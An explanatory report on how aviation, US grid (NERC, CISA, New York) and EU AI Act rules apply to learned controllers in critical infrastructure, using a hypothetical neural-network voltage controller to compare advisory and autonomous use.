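The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been jointly developing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The first edition is meant to cover networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change in flight. It would therefore exclude controllers that learn by trial and error, even if their weights no longer change. Compliance would help with certification only once authorities accepted it as evidence.

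### Power grids in the United States

NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, writes standards that become binding in the United States once FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. In March 2026 FERC approved 11 revised cybersecurity standards, according to the Federal Register (2026). Their main purpose is to let utilities run several virtual computers on one machine, not to regulate AI.

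NERC's cybersecurity standards can still apply to a learned component. They cover equipment on the transmission grid whose failure or misuse would harm reliable operation within 15 minutes. Utilities cannot argue that a backup would prevent the harm. A fast controller easily meets the 15-minute test, but a day-ahead forecaster probably does not.

One of these standards, CIP-010, requires utilities to control changes to a system's configuration. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier's update can change a model's recommendations without changing the utility's recorded configuration. The update may then bypass the utility's approval process. Ampyx Cyber sells advice on such problems, but the gap is plausible because the standard's records list software versions and network connections, not what a model does.

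CISA has the most detailed advice for grid operators. It advises them to test an AI system first on dedicated equipment, then on more realistic systems with real hardware, and finally in live operation. It also tells them to log inputs and outputs, set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and know the states in which the AI can fail. Operators should also compare the numbers of false alarms and real events, which would expose an alarm that is wrong 49 times out of 50. The advice on testing does not mention mathematical proof.

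CISA's strongest warning is about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. For other AI, it recommends limiting active control without a person in the loop. It also acknowledges that existing AI standards are mostly for office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

As a first step, New York's utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water companies on 17 September 2026 to list all their AI systems and disclose their AI policies by 16 November. According to Utility Dive, the regulator was concerned about "functional brittleness" and cyberattacks, among other risks. It plans to check whether the companies' procedures are adequate and robust, but this won't necessarily show whether their models are.

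The order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A hand-written forecasting program could meet this definition. Two utilities with the same equipment might therefore submit quite different lists. A list alone would also not show whether an error in a component could reach the grid.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The *provider*, usually the developer, must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. The article lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It does not set a value of ε, an error rate or a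 method of verification.

Other articles require risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight. Providers must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it.

EU law treats AI systems as high-risk if they serve as *safety components* in road traffic management or in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

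The amendment also postponed the rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Safety components of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Safety components of products such as lifts | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
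| Machinery | By 2 August 2028, through the EU's separate machinery law |
| Road vehicles, rail and aviation | When each sector's own law includes similar requirements |

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to vehicles, trains and aircraft, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes the rules for these sectors. A driverless car is therefore not directly subject to Article 15, though a learned traffic-signal controller may be from December 2027.

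Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that infrastructure systems on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply with the Act only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. This exemption covers a whole product type, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

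The exemption gives suppliers a reason not to change an old design, because any "significant change" ends it. The amendment does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as one. If it does, a supplier that finds a weakness might have to choose between leaving it in place and bringing the whole system up to the new standard.

### A learned voltage controller

Suppose a European grid company buys a neural network that recommends settings for its transformers' tap changers. At first, an operator decides whether to follow each recommendation. Later, the company lets the network send the commands itself, as Swissgrid did with its tool for control energy. (Switzerland is outside the EU, so the AI Act does not apply to grid operation there.) The table also includes the rules that would apply to a similar controller in the United States.

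| Rule | The network advises an operator | The network acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, classification | Unclear, because the operator can stop a bad command | Probably high-risk if a failure could endanger people |
| AI Act, human oversight (if high-risk) | The operator must be able to judge and reject the advice, and be aware of the tendency to trust it too much | Someone must be able to monitor the system, override it and stop it |
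| AI Act, Article 15 (if high-risk) | Applies in full | Applies in full |
| TR 5469 | Probably level C | Level C with separate protection, A1 if the network is itself the protection |
| CISA | Include the advice in the normal approval process | Add safety thresholds, other sensors and points where a person can intervene |
| NERC cybersecurity standards | Depends on whether bad advice could cause harm within 15 minutes | Almost certainly apply on the transmission grid |
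| New York's order | Listed | Listed |

If the network only advises an operator, it may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The provider could argue that a wrong recommendation endangers nobody because the operator checks it. The Act also exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment and pose no significant risk, although the provider must document its reasons and register the system. These arguments are weak if the operator has seconds to decide and nearly always accepts the advice, because the network would then control the voltage in practice.

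When the network acts alone, the main question is whether its failure would endanger health and safety. In Afrin and Ardakanian's simulation, false readings led a controller to push voltages outside their limits. Whether such violations would endanger anyone depends on their size and on the protective devices. The AI Act does not make clear whether to assume those devices work when judging a failure. If protection counts, a good monitor and fallback could take the network out of the high-risk category. Applying NERC's rule against counting backups would prevent this.

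A provider might argue from an older passage in the Act's preamble that its voltage controller is not a safety component, but the argument would probably fail. The passage describes safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that are "not necessary in order for the system to function", and a grid can't function for long without voltage control. However, the Act's articles, which outrank the preamble, also count any component whose failure endangers health and safety, and the 2026 amendment kept that test.

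Responsibility can also move from the supplier to the grid company. If the supplier sold the neural network only to give advice and the company connects it to the tap changers, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to produce the documentation and meet Article 15 itself. The original supplier must normally help by disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing, but it is exempt if it clearly ruled out such a change of use. The grid company might then not even have the network's weights, which a verifier needs.

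The provider of a high-risk voltage controller checks its own compliance, because among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. An independent body may therefore first examine the evidence after an incident, when an authority asks for the documents.

The change of role matters more to the engineers than the legal category suggests. If the network only advises a careful operator, testing single recommendations may be enough. Once it acts alone, its commands affect its later inputs, so the company needs evidence about the whole loop. Article 15 requires providers to address feedback loops only in systems that keep learning after sale and whose biased outputs might influence later inputs. That requirement doesn't cover networks with fixed weights, although they can also make a grid unstable.

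### Do rules for hand-written software fit learned components?

Software safety standards rely on engineers being able to trace each requirement to particular lines of code and test those lines. This works badly for a neural network, because its code is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions. For example, the imperfect copy of u = −0.7x that made the one-variable plant oscillate has four ReLU units. At x = 1 some are on and others are off, so a single test there runs every line of the loop and both branches of the ReLU function. The test report would show full coverage without revealing the oscillation.

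Much of the older framework still fits machine-learning components. A requirement that a temperature stay below 60 °C is the same whether engineers wrote the controller by hand or trained it. Engineers can also apply the existing standards to a hand-written monitor and fallback, and treat the network as a part that may fail at any time. This seems the most practical approach for now, at least where a safe fallback exists. It doesn't help with a camera that has to recognise pedestrians, because no simple program can check the camera's answer. Such components need standards like ISO/PAS 8800, and evidence about the training data has to replace some of the evidence about code.

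### Can anyone enforce "appropriate" robustness?

Article 15 is vague enough that a provider could choose an easy test. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, deliberately chosen input changes of up to 5% harmed a learned controller far more than random changes within the same limit. A provider could report only the random test and call the controller robust to changes of up to 5%. An authority that objected would have to show that deliberately chosen changes were the appropriate test for that grid.

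Defenders of the wording can argue that a fixed number in the law would be worse. A 5% limit may be too strict for a weather reading but far too loose for a frequency reading, where 5% of 50 hertz is 2.5 hertz, enough to cause a blackout. EU product laws usually state general aims and leave the details to technical standards, and companies that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply. Regulators can also punish clear neglect with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

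That defence depends on good standards, and the EU gave late standards as one reason for postponing the rules. Until good standards exist, an authority could probably act against a provider that did no robustness tests, but would struggle to act against one that chose convenient tests. Requiring providers to publish the set of perturbations, and to say whether their evidence is a proof, a search or a random test, would make weak claims easier to recognise without fixing one value of ε for everyone.

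The 2026 amendment may make one part of Article 15 harder to enforce. It confirms that a product that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general cybersecurity law, is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem, so a controller might meet those requirements without a thorough test of its neural network. The presumption does not cover accuracy or robustness to ordinary faults.

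### Do strict rules keep useful systems out?

EU lawmakers accepted part of this complaint. They wrote that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly. But they blamed late standards and late preparation by national authorities, not the strictness of Article 15. They named no grid or traffic system that the rules had kept out of use, and the high-risk rules have not yet applied to any such system.

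The American approach to regulating cars has let companies gather evidence quickly. Waymo built its safety record by driving on public roads, which it could not have done if regulators had required that proof first. The same approach allowed Tesla to put FSD on public roads, and NHTSA opened its investigation only after crashes had happened.

Letting companies learn from operation suits a forecaster whose errors cost money, and perhaps it suits cars too. It suits a voltage controller much less, because serious failures may be decades apart. For such a controller, a reasonable compromise is a period in which the network only advises the operator. The company can record what the network would have done and compare it with what the operator did. But these records cover only states that the operator's decisions produced, so they can't replace evidence about how the system would behave with the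 network in control.
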